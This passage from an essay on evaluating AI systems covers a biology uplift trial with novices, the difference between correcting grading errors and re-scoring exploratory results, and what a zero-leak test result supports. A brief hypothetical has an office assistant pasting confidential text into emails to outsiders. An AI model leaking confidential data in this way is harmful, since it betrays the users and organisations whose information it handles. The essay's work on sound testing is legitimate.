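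The result is strong evidence against a large effect. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with language models to 6.9 points better, which excludes the 21.6-point gain in the plan. If the true completion rate with language models had been 27 percent, as the median forecaster expected, about one trial in a million would have had four or fewer completions.

But the result doesn't show that the models were useless. The interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of the group never uploaded an image to them. However, heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells.

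Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the low completion rates "limit informativeness". In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, nevertheless calls the result very informative, because it surprised forecasters and gave future trials a baseline for novices. Both descriptions can be right, because the trial is much more informative about large effects than about modest ones. The forecasters seem to have understood this. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

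### What the later analyses add

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of any benefit was 85.5 percent. They labelled this analysis "post-hoc", meaning that they devised it after they had the results.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The language model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps. The estimated probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 percent across the tasks. They called these analyses exploratory.

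The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches a task's fourth step has also passed the first three. The count also depends on which steps were chosen. For virus production, the registered halfway milestone required at least 25 percent of cells to take up the DNA, and ten people in each group reached it. The later analysis used a 5 percent threshold, which put the language model group ahead. There may be a good reason for the lower threshold, but a reader can't tell how the count would change with other choices.

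The labels are clear, but the paper's wording is sometimes bolder. Its discussion says that language models improved performance at growing cells, though "may have improved" would be fairer. In the planned comparison, 68.8 percent succeeded with the models and 55.3 percent without, which just missed significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), and the language model group succeeded about six days sooner. But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

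### Choosing the next trial's main outcome

These analyses are most useful for planning. *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology* recommends collecting follow-up data to turn an exploratory finding into a confirmatory one. The trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says the team intends to repeat and refine the method.

Repeating the trial with the same main outcome could easily produce another floor effect. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of participants with language models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. With a baseline of 6.6 percent, a trial would need about 630 people, four times as many as the first one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

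The success rate for growing cells is close to the middle of the scale, so it has room to rise or fall. If the true gain is 13.5 points, about 315 people would be enough to detect it. But that was the largest gain among the five tasks, so it is probably partly luck. Detecting a gain half that size would take roughly 1,200 people. Even if language models help people grow cells, they may not help them make a virus, which is the ability that matters for the threat.

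A better main outcome would be the furthest step each person reaches, with the steps and their thresholds fixed before the trial. This would count the progress of people who don't finish. Full completion can remain a secondary outcome for comparison with 2025. The researchers would also need to check that people who get further are more likely to finish eventually, perhaps by giving some participants more time. Otherwise, an effect on the new score may have little to do with danger.

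### Corrections, re-scores and linked estimates

Much of the dispute disappears once testers separate three pairs of actions that are easy to confuse.

**Correcting a grading error and changing the measure.** A grading error is a mark that doesn't follow the test's written rule. Suppose the company with the office assistant rereads its 200 transcripts and finds three in which the assistant pasted confidential text into an email. If the plan defined a leak as sending confidential content to an outsider, the grader made three mistakes and the corrected score is 3 out of 200. If the plan counted only attached files, the score on the planned measure is still zero, and the three cases are an important new finding on a different measure.

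Asjad corrected errors of the first kind in his study of models that tidy up decompiled code. At first, the tidied code's test pass rate seemed about 20 percentage points lower than the raw code's. But the scoring software couldn't handle functions the model had renamed or some of the comments it had added, although the prompt required both. After the repairs, 75 of 125 tidied programs passed, compared with 77 of 125 raw ones. Asjad had looked for a fault because the original gap seemed implausible. To limit the bias this could cause, he wrote down each repair rule before coding it and kept the old numbers on record.

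**Adding an exploratory re-score without replacing the verdict.** Asjad planned two statistical tests to compare familiar programs with new ones, and both narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079 and 0.081). A third method gave an interval that excluded zero. He reported all three but left the verdict as "undecided", because switching to the third would have meant choosing a test by its result. Researchers who re-score agent benchmarks can likewise print the new ranking beside the official one.

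A tester can make a re-score more convincing by registering the plan for it first, as *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* recommends for stored data in general. Someone who hasn't seen the outputs could write the scoring rule, and the graders could work without knowing which model produced which answer. These steps don't remove the chance variation in a single run. When Asjad reran part of his study from identical inputs, every verdict was the same, but the smallest effect he could reliably detect in the main comparison rose by 44 percent.

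When METR re-estimated earlier models' time horizons on its enlarged task suite, the new estimates didn't change how many tasks each model had passed in the original suite. A table of results should therefore show both the old score and the new estimate, each with its date.

A company can still act on exploratory evidence. For example, it can delay a release because a re-score found three leaks, without claiming that its planned test found them.

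### What 0 out of 200 supports

Suppose all the company knows is that its grader flagged no leaks in 200 tasks. It can defend these three statements:

- **"The grader flagged no leaks in 200 tasks."** This is the observation itself, and it stays true even if the grader turns out to be poor.
- **"If the grader catches every leak and the tasks are independent, the leak rate on tasks like these is probably below 1.5 percent."** The conditions are part of the claim, and the company should remove or adjust the bound if they fail.
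- **"This test can't tell an assistant that never leaks from one that leaks once in 500 tasks."** The second assistant would also score zero about two times out of three.

The same result doesn't support these three:

- **"The assistant doesn't leak confidential documents."** The test leaves room for rare leaks, and for common ones that the grader can't recognise.
- **"The assistant is as safe as a competitor that also scored zero."** One could leak several times as often as the other.
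- **"The test failed, so the behaviour is probably there."** A broken test gives no reason to think so.

The last mistake is easy to make because a tester who learns that her test was broken should become more worried than she was just before. Suppose she started with a 10 percent chance that the assistant leaks in 1 percent of tasks and a 90 percent chance that it never leaks. A clean result from a working test would lower the chance of leaks to about 1.5 percent. If she then learns that the grader could not have flagged anything, she should return to 10 percent, because the clean result should not have reassured her. She still has no new evidence of leaks, and would need some, such as an actual leak in the transcripts, to go above 10 percent.

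The biology trial likewise doesn't show that language models didn't help, and its small size doesn't mean that they probably did. The later analyses give some reason to expect a modest benefit, but the small number of completions doesn't.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about how often exploratory re-scores hold up in fresh tests, which nobody has measured well. Asjad's study has two discouraging examples, both effects that looked significant with 12 programs in each comparison (p = 0.021 and 0.034). When he extended the comparisons to all 25 and 20 available programs, neither effect was significant, and one had changed direction.

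Two cases are far too few to support a general rule. Researchers could collect 50 published re-scores that changed a conclusion, freeze each new scoring rule, and apply it to new items and new outputs. If 40 of the 50 conclusions held up, the true share would probably be between about 67 and 89 percent, and readers could give a typical re-score considerable weight. If only 15 held up, testers would have good reason to treat re-scores as ideas for the next test. The study should report corrected grading errors separately from new measures, because the corrections will probably hold up much more often. It should also include a sample of planned results, which don't always hold up either.

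An experiment could test Kerr's worry about hindsight. Several teams would receive the same stored outputs and look for faults in the scoring. Half the teams would hear that the original test had found an effect, and the other half that it had found none. If both groups proposed much the same repairs, Rubin's confidence in published reasons would look justified. If the teams tended to find faults that reversed whatever result they had heard, testers should leave re-scoring to people who don't know the original result.
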